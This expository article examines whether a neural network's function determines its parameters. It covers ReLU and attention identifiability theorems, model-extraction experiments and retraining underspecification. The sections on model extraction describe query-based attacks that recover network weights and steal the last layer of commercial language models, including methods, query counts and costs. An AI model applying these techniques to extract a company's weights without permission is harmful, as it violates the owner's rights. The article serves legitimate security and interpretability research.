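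Two things can go wrong, and the first is that a crease can be invisible. In the example, the crease along x₁ = 0 is visible only above the point (0, 1). Below that point, the second-layer neuron is inactive on both sides of the line, so the output is zero on both sides. To rule this out, Phuong and Lampert relied on transparent layers, in which every input considered activates at least one neuron. Phuong's thesis supplied the phrase "redundant degrees of freedom".

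The other difficulty is that an exact coincidence can hide which layer a crease came from. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give a function with three creases that run outwards from the point (1, 0). Here are two networks that compute it:

A: ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), with h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

B: −ReLU(g₁ − g₂ − 1), with g₁ = ReLU(x₂ + 1) and g₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁ + 1)

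At (3, 0.5), for instance, both give −0.5. The crease along x₂ = 0 comes from the first layer in network A but from the second layer in network B, where the first layer produces the crease along x₁ = 2x₂ + 1. The creases of both second-layer neurons in network A happen to reach the line x₂ = 0 at the same point, and a slight change to one weight would separate them. Mathematicians call settings without such coincidences generic. Almost all settings are generic, but a theorem that compares only generic settings would not cover network A.

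This matters for the older theorems, which prove uniqueness among different sets of networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) shows how to reconstruct a network if each neuron's crease crosses the creases of all neurons in the neighbouring layers and every crease is visible. As Grillo and Montúfar explain, this proves uniqueness only among networks that meet the same conditions. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that, for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, some parameter settings are unique among generic ones. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covers networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar think that the construction in this last paper may not keep every necessary crease visible, because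 a later layer can be inactive where two creases cross.

The theorem by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues has the different advantage of requiring the two networks to agree only on some region of inputs, such as the region that the data come from. If the networks agree there and meet the theorem's condition on the parameters, they have the same parameters up to trivial symmetries, and so they agree on all other inputs too. For networks that meet the condition, perfect knowledge of the outputs on one region would therefore settle the first of our four questions as well as the second. But the theorem requires exact agreement on all of the region's infinitely many inputs.

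### The 2026 theorem and what "most" means in its title

Grillo and Montúfar removed most of the restrictions on shape. An architecture specifies the number of inputs and outputs, the number of layers, and the width of each layer, which is its number of neurons. They proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has a non-empty open set of parameter settings that are identifiable up to reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. This means that any other setting of the same architecture that computes the same function, even a non-generic one, differs only by these operations.

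From this they derive the functional dimension, which here means the highest rank that any parameter setting of the architecture can reach. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The two-neuron network fits this formula, with 9 − 2 = 7. A network for classifying handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. It has 89,610 parameters and 200 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 89,410. At settings that reach this rank, only 200 independent directions in parameter space, about 0.2% of the total, leave the function unchanged.

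The proof constructs a suitable network layer by layer. On a chosen region of inputs, the neurons of each layer have nearly parallel creases that don't meet, and the next layer's creases cut across all of them. Every layer is transparent on the region, so all the crossings appear in the output. Small changes to the parameters move the creases slightly but preserve the crossings, which gives an open set of parameter settings. At this stage the settings are unique only among generic ones. Grillo and Montúfar exclude the non-generic settings by comparing dimensions. Non-generic settings are so rare that the set of functions they compute has a lower dimension than the set of functions computed by the open set. The open set must therefore contain a smaller one whose functions no non-generic setting can compute.

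The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't imply that most parameter settings of an architecture are identifiable, or that trained networks are. An open set contains every setting close enough to each of its members, so it has some volume, but this may be a tiny share of the parameter space.

A considerable share of parameter settings can be unidentifiable, even in an architecture the theorem covers. A second-layer ReLU neuron receives only numbers that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every network input. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and each parameter is independently equally likely to be positive or negative. A given second-layer neuron then has three negative parameters with probability 1/8, and at least one of the two neurons does with probability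 15/64, so about 23% of settings are unidentifiable for this reason alone. Widening the first layer almost eliminates this cause. With 100 neurons there, the probability for each second-layer neuron is only 1 in 2¹⁰¹.

Some changes other than reorderings and rescalings also preserve a ReLU network's function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls these "hidden symmetries". Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated how often randomly initialised networks have them. The probability of having none fell towards zero as they added layers, and rose towards one as they made the layers and the input wider. Modern networks are both deep and wide, so this result doesn't settle how common hidden symmetries are in them. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question.

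Grillo and Montúfar note that if one generic setting of a polynomial network is identifiable, all generic settings are. In ReLU networks, by contrast, generic settings may not be identifiable even if some settings are, as Gegenfurtner (2026) points out in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. The paper completely describes the equivalents of generic settings for three-layer networks with a bottleneck. Such a description is still missing for deeper networks in general.

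### Networks with no spare neuron and many equivalents

Grillo and Montúfar prove that a ReLU network can have hidden symmetries even when none of its neurons can be removed. Their result covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, a width of at least two in every layer, including the output, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Each of these architectures has a non-empty open set of parameter settings that are minimal but still belong to continuous families of settings that compute the same function.

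The reason is that some ReLU neurons never switch off. Suppose that two neurons in the last hidden layer have only positive weights and biases. What they receive is never negative, so they are always active and leave no crease. Let g and h be the numbers they receive, and let the neurons compute

p = g + h + 1 and q = g + 2h + 1.

Suppose the network's first output uses p and its second uses q. We can replace p with p′ = p + 0.1q, which is 1.1g + 1.2h + 1.1, and subtract 0.1q in the first output. The new neuron is also always active, and the network's function is unchanged. We could also have added 0.11q or 0.12q, or mixed some of p into q. The two neurons have four such directions of change. Two are ordinary rescalings, so two hidden directions remain.

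One always-active neuron cannot replace both, because the two outputs need different sums. Grillo and Montúfar prove the general case by counting dimensions again. The set of functions in their construction has two dimensions fewer than the set for the full architecture, while removing any neuron would lower the dimension by at least three. Smaller networks therefore cannot compute all of the functions in the construction, and the ones they miss form an open set of minimal examples.

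This limits what anyone can conclude about single neurons from a network's behaviour. In the example, the function determines the total contribution of the pair p and q but not how the two neurons divide it. A statement such as "this neuron computes g + h + 1" is true of one network and false of another that computes the same function.

### Finite samples and nearly equal functions

In practice, an observer has a list of inputs and outputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc asked in 2022 what an observer can determine about a deep ReLU network from such a list. They multiply the weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output. A small enough change in the parameters normally leaves the same neurons active on each input in the list. The outputs then depend on the parameters only through these path products, and do so linearly.

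The path products are not independent of one another. The digit network has 78.4 million paths from input to output but only 89,610 parameters, so most lists of path products do not correspond to any setting of the parameters. The possible lists form a curved surface. The lists that reproduce the observed outputs form a flat space, because the equations are linear. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the sample determines the parameters locally, up to rescaling, exactly when the flat space meets the nearby part of the surface at a single point. They then replace the surface with its flat approximation to get conditions that a computer can check by calculating ranks. One condition is necessary for local identifiability, and another, nearly the same, is sufficient.

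Stock and Gribonval had earlier given a condition under which some finite sample identifies the parameters locally, but no way to test a particular sample. For the digit network, which outputs 10 numbers per input, reaching rank 89,410 takes at least 8,941 inputs. Like the rank test in the previous section, this test can miss equivalent parameters far from the original ones. But a sample's failure is useful to a company that wants to keep its parameters secret, because a sample that doesn't determine the parameters locally can't determine them globally.

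If a sample determined a network's parameters globally, and its outputs came from a network of the same architecture, then every perfect fit to the sample would give the same network up to trivial symmetries, regardless of random initialization. A sample cannot determine the parameters this way when the network has far more parameters than data.

The results so far assume exact outputs. Approximate outputs require a stronger property called inverse stability, which means that nearly equal functions must have nearly equal parameters, apart from trivial symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2023) report that this fails in general when the distance between functions is the largest difference between their outputs. For every depth, every practical activation function and every architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs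 shrink to zero everywhere while their parameters must grow without limit.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to show this. The function

n·ReLU(x + 1/n²) − 2n·ReLU(x) + n·ReLU(x − 1/n²)

is zero except for a narrow spike at x = 0, whose height is 1/n. With n = 1,000,000, the output never exceeds one millionth, so the function is almost the same as that of a network with all its parameters at zero. But at the top of the spike the slope drops by two million. The incoming and outgoing weights of the neuron responsible have a product of that size, so however we rescale them, at least one must be above 1,400.

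In this example the difference in parameters hardly affects the output, so an observer who knows the function to within one millionth may still know very little about the weights. One remedy is to compare slopes as well as outputs, since the spike is low but steep. Researchers have used a measure of this kind to prove inverse stability for some networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues described such results for deep ReLU networks as still to be established.

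### Attention layers in transformers

Large language models are transformers, which none of the theorems above cover. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and its attention layers mix information between them. In a simplified attention layer, the new vector for token a is a weighted average of all the old ones:

new xₐ = Σ exp(xₐ·Mx_b) x_b / Σ exp(xₐ·Mx_b), where both sums run over every token b.

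The score matrix M determines how strongly each token influences token a. The network stores M as a product QKᵀ of a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. If we multiply Q by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to K, neither the product nor the network's function changes. A ReLU neuron has one such freedom, its scale. An attention head (a unit of attention with its own matrices) has 128² = 16,384 if its queries and keys have length 128. If its values have the same length, the matrices that transform the averaged vectors add another 16,384. With token vectors of length 4,096, the head has about 2.1 million parameters, and the 32,768 freedoms equal 1.6% of that number.

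For a single layer with several heads, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the only other symmetry is reordering the heads, under assumptions that randomly initialised layers of the usual dimensions satisfy. The layer's function thus depends on two matrix products for each head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies a more general layer, in which the score matrix can vary with the distance between two tokens.

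A stack of attention layers is harder to analyse. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* described the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since solved an important case, with one head per layer and no skip connections (links that add a layer's input to its output). The function then determines every layer's score matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices, which transform the vectors between layers. It doesn't determine Q and K separately, or the individual value matrices. The theorem holds for all parameter settings except a set of zero volume. In that respect it is stronger than the ReLU theorem, which is guaranteed to hold only on some open set of parameter settings.

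The proof begins with inputs whose tokens are all identical. Averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so the output depends only on the combined value matrix, and the observer can determine that matrix from it. Next, the observer moves the tokens slightly apart. Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, with values 1.1 and 0.9, and every layer has M = 1 and leaves the values otherwise unchanged. After the first layer the tokens are about 1.0110 and 1.0090. Their midpoint has risen by 0.01, and with M = 2 it would have risen by about 0.02, so the observer can determine M from the midpoint. But the gap between the tokens has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.002, so the second layer moves the midpoint by only about one millionth, and the third by about 10⁻¹⁸.

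Because each layer's effect is so much smaller than the previous layer's, the observer can recover the layers in order, subtracting the exact effect of the known layers before recovering the next. This requires high precision. An observer working from the function's derivatives at zero needs derivatives of order 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four.

At some exceptional parameter settings, some parameters cannot be identified from the function at all. If one layer has M = 0, all tokens receive the same plain average, so they become identical and the score matrices of all later layers have no effect on the output. Konda points out that no additional tests or precision could show even whether one of these later matrices is zero. In general, we can infer a property of a network's parameters from its function only if the property is the same for every parameter setting in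 the fibre. A safety argument based on inferring something about a model's internal computation from its behaviour has to meet this condition before we ask how many tests are enough.

### Rounding and training

All these theorems treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Konda tested the effect of rounding on a stack of three attention layers with 96 parameters and very small query and key weights. The exact rank is 52, and the other 44 directions are true symmetries. In standard double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and with an ordinary threshold for ignoring tiny values, the calculated rank was 40. The twelve missing directions belonged to the last layer. They do affect the function, and a calculation with 120 digits detected them, but the usual software does not distinguish them from symmetries.

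Noise has a similar effect. In another test, Konda estimated one parameter in the last layer from a noisy output, assuming that the observer knew everything else. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷, the typical error rose from 0.5% to 131% of the parameter's value. These figures come from small, artificial networks close to the exceptional settings. Practical transformers have skip connections, which can counteract the shrinking of differences between tokens, so the problem may be much milder in these transformers.

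Another gap between the theorems and practice is that a real observer can test only finitely many inputs. The arguments about creases assume the observer knows where each crease lies, but an observer with a fixed list of outputs can tell only that the function changes slope somewhere between two tested inputs. An observer who can choose new inputs can search for the crease, as the practical attacks on networks do.

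The theorems describe sets of possible parameter settings, but they don't show where in these sets training ends up, and training doesn't choose from them evenly. Trained networks may be more redundant than random ones. If a first-layer ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training example, plain gradient descent never changes its parameters, so it keeps outputting zero on those examples. The result about noisy gradient descent drifting towards degenerate solutions also suggests this, although it doesn't cover ReLU networks. We can't tell from either argument how many hidden symmetries a particular trained network has. For attention, Konda leaves for future work how common weakly identifiable directions are in trained models and how much they matter.

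## Experiments that recover parameters by querying a network

In a recovery experiment, researchers take a network whose parameters they know and let a program submit inputs and read the outputs. They then compare the program's inferred parameters with the true ones. The uniqueness theorems, which rely on the geometry of creases, give conditions under which the parameters can be recovered from perfect information, and the experiments show how much can still be recovered with rounded numbers and a limited number of queries. Most of this work, known as model extraction, comes from security research, because companies that sell access to a model usually want to keep its parameters secret.

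### Why it helps to choose the inputs

Inferring a network from randomly drawn inputs is hard in general. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) note that the known successes are limited to particular input distributions and networks with only one or two layers. Their program chooses its own inputs instead.

Suppose a ReLU network has a crease between two inputs. An experimenter can test the midpoint, see which half contains the change of slope, and repeat. Thirty repetitions locate the crease to within about a billionth of the original distance. Next, the experimenter changes one input number at a time. If the slope in the direction x₁ jumps by 6 at the crease and the slope in the direction x₂ jumps by 2, the neuron's weight on x₁ is three times the size of its weight on x₂. Increasing both numbers equally gives a jump of 8 if the weights have the same sign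 and 4 if they have opposite signs.

The necessary inputs lie just on either side of a crease and differ in a single pixel, so a fixed set of photographs would almost never contain them. A fixed dataset may also never activate a neuron, as in the two-neuron network, while an experimenter can look for inputs that do.

The crease doesn't show which side the neuron is active on. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) switch at the same place with the same jump in slope, and differ only by z, a straight-line function that might come from the rest of the network. So the experimenter has to work out the sign of each neuron separately, which caused much of the difficulty in later experiments.

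### Small ReLU networks

Rolnick and Körding tested their method on untrained networks and on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. Their program received exact outputs and no information about the architecture. It recovered the first layer of two-, three- and four-layer networks very precisely, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The method fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs.

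Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem as code-breaking, with the parameters in the role of a cipher's secret key. They needed far fewer queries. For a network with 210 parameters, they report about 65,500 queries, compared with 4.2 million for Rolnick and Körding's method, and a much smaller error. These are some of their results:

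| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 210 | 65,500 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The largest of these networks took less than an hour to recover, at about 30 queries per parameter. But the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, including ones no real image would contain, and received the raw output to about 16 digits. Carlini and colleagues write that adding noise, or returning only a label such as "7", would easily break the attack.

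In some cases they copied the function but could not match the weights. The outputs of the copy and the original differed by less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on all but about one input in a billion, yet their matching procedure found no reordering and rescaling that aligned the two sets of weights. They suspected that these networks had equivalents that reordering and rescaling don't produce. Hidden symmetries of the kind Grillo and Montúfar study could explain this, although the matching procedure may have failed.

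### Deeper networks

Carlini and colleagues found the signs of the neurons by trying combinations, which takes up to 1,024 attempts for a layer of 10 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a much faster method and reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters in eight hidden layers. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues explain in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this experiment assumed the attacker already had the absolute values of the weights. When other researchers ran the whole procedure, it didn't get beyond the third layer.

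Liu and colleagues found two reasons for this. In deeper layers, the measurements often gave too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and the program sometimes attributed creases from later layers to the layer it was working on. After correcting for both, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only the generous access described above. The copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on 73% of the input region. The digit-recognition version has only about 6,800 parameters, far fewer than the largest network of 2020, so this was an advance in depth rather than size. With 16 neurons per layer, the program failed at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 neurons, and those imprecisely.

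The 73% can be this low for a nearly complete set of weights because a few missing weights can affect many inputs. In a separate, easier test on the digit network, Liu and colleagues gave the program the correct earlier layers each time it attacked a new one. The program made about 209 million queries and recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but at least one of the 19 it missed comes into play on about 26% of inputs.

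Eight of the 19 missing weights were unreachable, and doubling the number of crease points used did not recover them. A small network shows how this happens:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 2) + w·ReLU(x) − 1), where w is positive.

The second-layer neuron switches on at x = −1. ReLU(x) is zero there, so measurements at that crease give no information about w. But w affects the output, since f(1) = 2 + w. The function determines w in this case, because the slope changes from 1 to 1 + w at x = 0. Liu and colleagues' method misses such a weight because it measures a neuron's incoming weights only at that neuron's own crease. A failed recovery therefore doesn't prove that the parameters are unidentifiable, since it may result from a limitation of the method.

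### Seeing only the labels

Most users of an image classifier don't see its raw output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) lists five levels of access: the most likely label, that label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few labels, the probabilities of all labels, and the raw output. Earlier researchers had regarded returning only labels as a defence.

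Returning only labels doesn't fully protect a network's parameters. An attacker can still find the boundary where the label changes, for example from "dog" to "car". This boundary is straight except where a neuron switches on or off, where it bends, so the attacker can use the bends to locate points where neurons switch. In 2025 Carlini and other researchers argued that an attacker could recover a whole network this way with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the network's size, roughly as a fixed power of it.

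Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that this kind of extraction is polynomial for deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer on pictures of digits and clothes, and found neurons that hardly ever switched between active and inactive. The probability of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is inactive on only one random input in a trillion, an attacker who samples at random needs about a trillion queries to see it switch off. The attacker can leave out a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output. But leaving out one that is always active also makes the estimates for later layers wrong.

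Ito and colleagues propose to infer the effect of such neurons from the creases of the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as those neurons don't switch, but it may have different parameters. The earlier example of the two always-active neurons p and q shows why, since the function doesn't determine their individual weights. The function may determine the weights of a neuron that switches very rarely, but finding them would take too many queries to be feasible. The copy and the original may then give different outputs on the rare inputs where that neuron does switch, and random testing would practically never find such an input.

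Newer work tries to relax the other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) considers attackers who don't know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses recovering all the parameters from labels alone.

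### Distillation copies behaviour

Someone who only wants a model that behaves like another can use distillation, which trains a second model (the student) in the ordinary way, but with the outputs of the first (the teacher) in place of the right answers. The training loss measures only how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's on the inputs used, so it doesn't distinguish between students that give the same outputs on those inputs. The student may even have a different architecture.

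If the teacher is the two-neuron network, a student with neuron 1 split into two half-strength copies matches it on every input. A student with the wrong a₁ also matches it on any training inputs that leave neuron 1 inactive. More varied inputs would rule out the wrong a₁ but not the split neuron. In practice the student only approximates the teacher, so their parameters can differ even more.

Researchers distinguish between copying a model's accuracy and copying its function, which means matching its output on every input. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Jagielski and others that methods based on training are fundamentally limited in achieving the second goal.

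In special cases, imitation can recover the parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues list such results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, provided the student trains on enough normally distributed inputs. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines parameter extraction with distillation. Without such a guarantee, successful distillation is no evidence that the student works internally like its teacher, so examining the student's weights can't replace examining the teacher's.

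### The output layer of a language model

The methods for ReLU networks don't carry over to large language models. Those methods measure slopes by changing an input by a tiny amount, which an experimenter can't do to a word. Language models also use other activation functions, contain attention layers and skip connections, return outputs with limited precision, and are much larger than any network in the experiments above.

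Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started with the last layer instead. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix W.

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, s and t, might have a last layer that gives the scores s, t and s + t. The third score is then the sum of the other two for every prompt, so all the lists of scores lie in one plane. Anyone who sees enough of these lists can find the plane and infer from its dimension that the hidden state has two numbers. Similarly, one LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its lists of scores all lie in a subspace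 of 4,096 dimensions.

The subspace doesn't determine W exactly. The hidden state in the small model could instead consist of u = s + t and v = s − t, and a last layer that computes (u + v)/2, (u − v)/2 and u would give the same scores. With a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, this leaves a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix undetermined, or about 4.2 million numbers. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores if the rest of the model is a transformer with skip connections.

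With OpenAI's permission, they tested the method on its commercial models. For less than $20 in total, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, up to this freedom. The typical error was below 0.001, and the attack took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. They also found the length of the hidden state in two versions of GPT-3.5, at a cost of $200 and $800, but did not extract the last layers of these models. OpenAI confirmed the two lengths but asked them not to publish the figures.

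The attack depended on OpenAI and Google giving users probabilities for the top tokens and letting them adjust the scores. Both companies have since changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The last layer is also a small part of a model, with about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

The inner layers stay hidden because they are non-linear. If a hidden state always has the form (r, r²), only one number varies, but the possible states lie on a curve, so a method that looks for flat subspaces finds two dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) proposes to measure how many numbers vary independently along such a curved set. This can reveal the width of a narrow layer beneath the last one, but not its weights.

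In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond a single layer, and no one appears to have shown publicly since then that queries alone can recover the inner layers of a large language model. The successful experiments show that an attacker who can submit any input and see exact outputs can recover nearly all the parameters of a small ReLU network. They don't establish whether this is possible for large trained models, for which both the theory and the methods are incomplete. For now, an outside auditor who can only query such a model has no known way to obtain its weights, even if its function determines them.

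## Retraining experiments on models with equal test scores

Retraining experiments test whether the data determine the function a network learns, whereas the recovery experiments start from one finished network. Researchers train the same architecture on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They check that the resulting models have nearly equal test scores, then compare them on inputs unlike the training data. If the data and the training procedure determined the function, the models would agree on those inputs.

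D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case numbers determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak under the first setting and less than 5% under the second. The setting that the fitting program returns depends on the value of D it starts from.

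Underspecification shows up as disagreement between the copies, so poor results on unfamiliar inputs aren't enough to show it. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the labels in its training data, so other copies would probably rely on them too, and fail in the same way without them. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether the spread in the copies' results on unfamiliar inputs was large, whether the ordinary test score predicted it, and whether it reflected consistent differences between models or just luck.

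### Image classifiers and medical models

They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

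| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images didn't predict which model would cope best with a given corruption, and doing well on one corruption didn't reliably predict doing well on another. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the test, and the models' scores differed little when the brightness was changed.

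Accuracy also varied little on the objects in unusual settings, but the models still computed different functions. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on an average of 51% of these images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because models that misclassify about three-quarters of the images can do so in many different ways.

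In medicine, such differences can affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras. They had only 287 photographs from the new camera type, and scores vary more on small samples, but a statistical test suggested that sample size alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence for a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Its copies differed in accuracy on some skin types, but in three of the four groups with reported tests, sampling noise could easily account for the spread. The p-value for the remaining group was 0.03, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

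Another model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Fifteen versions, with five seeds for each of three network types, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main performance measure. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when a patient needs closer monitoring, so the schedule is a clue to how worried the doctors are. D'Amour and colleagues altered this schedule by shifting the recorded times of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly in different cases. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the training data allowed the models to rely on time stamps they didn't need.

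### A hundred copies of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same BERT parameters and differed only in the initial weights of a small added output layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average. Their scores on a separate test of grammar varied widely.

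McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that a model can't judge correctly by looking for shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy that always assumes shared words mean one sentence implies the other would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered the distinction. The copies behaved consistently in five of the test's six main categories, so the training left open how they would handle one particular distinction rather than grammar in general.

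Agreement between copies does not show that they are correct either. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies got the same 526 of 9,815 questions wrong, though McCoy and colleagues think some of the official answers are mistaken.

A spread in scores can also come from the test set. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of all possible inputs, but on different ones. A small test may contain more of one model's errors, and that model will score worse. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tunings each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but on an unlimited test set this would shrink to an estimated 0.21. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread was real. Small differences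 between seeds therefore need this check, but the choice of test questions can't explain a range as wide as 0% to 66%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found that the BERT copies that did relatively well on the shared-word sentences lie in separate basins from the copies that failed. A basin is a region of parameter space where the loss is low.

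D'Amour and colleagues extended this work by also changing the seed of the original training. They trained a larger BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each of several tasks. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right on the ordinary test. The researchers then took sentences that made the answer clear and measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in various occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Much of this variation came from the original training, and a model's ordinary test score was practically useless for predicting its correlation.

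D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture or training method. A good safety evaluation result for one model therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a model that the developer retrains in the same way.

### Why training favours simple functions

Many more parameter settings compute simple functions than complicated ones, so even a random choice of parameters favours simple functions. We therefore shouldn't infer that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the data.

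A single neuron shows how this works. Suppose it takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them output 0 for every input, and only one (w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1) computes the rule "output 1 if both inputs are 1". Now suppose the training data contain every input except (1, 1), all labelled 0. Only these 13 settings fit the data, so picking one of them at random gives "always 0" with probability 12/13.

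In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether real training resembles this kind of random choice. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits, stopping as soon as it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They did this a million times and recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. A network of this size could fit the training data and still produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists of answers, but a few tens of these lists accounted for 90% of the runs.

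Mingard and colleagues also estimated how often each list would come up if somebody drew parameters at random and kept only the settings that fit all the training images. Almost no random setting fits 10,000 images, so they approximated the draw with a Gaussian process, which is exact for infinitely wide networks. For the lists that came up most often, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the probabilities of different lists can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The trained networks misclassified 1.9% of the test images on average, compared with 1.6% for the approximated draw. They found similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of gradient descent.

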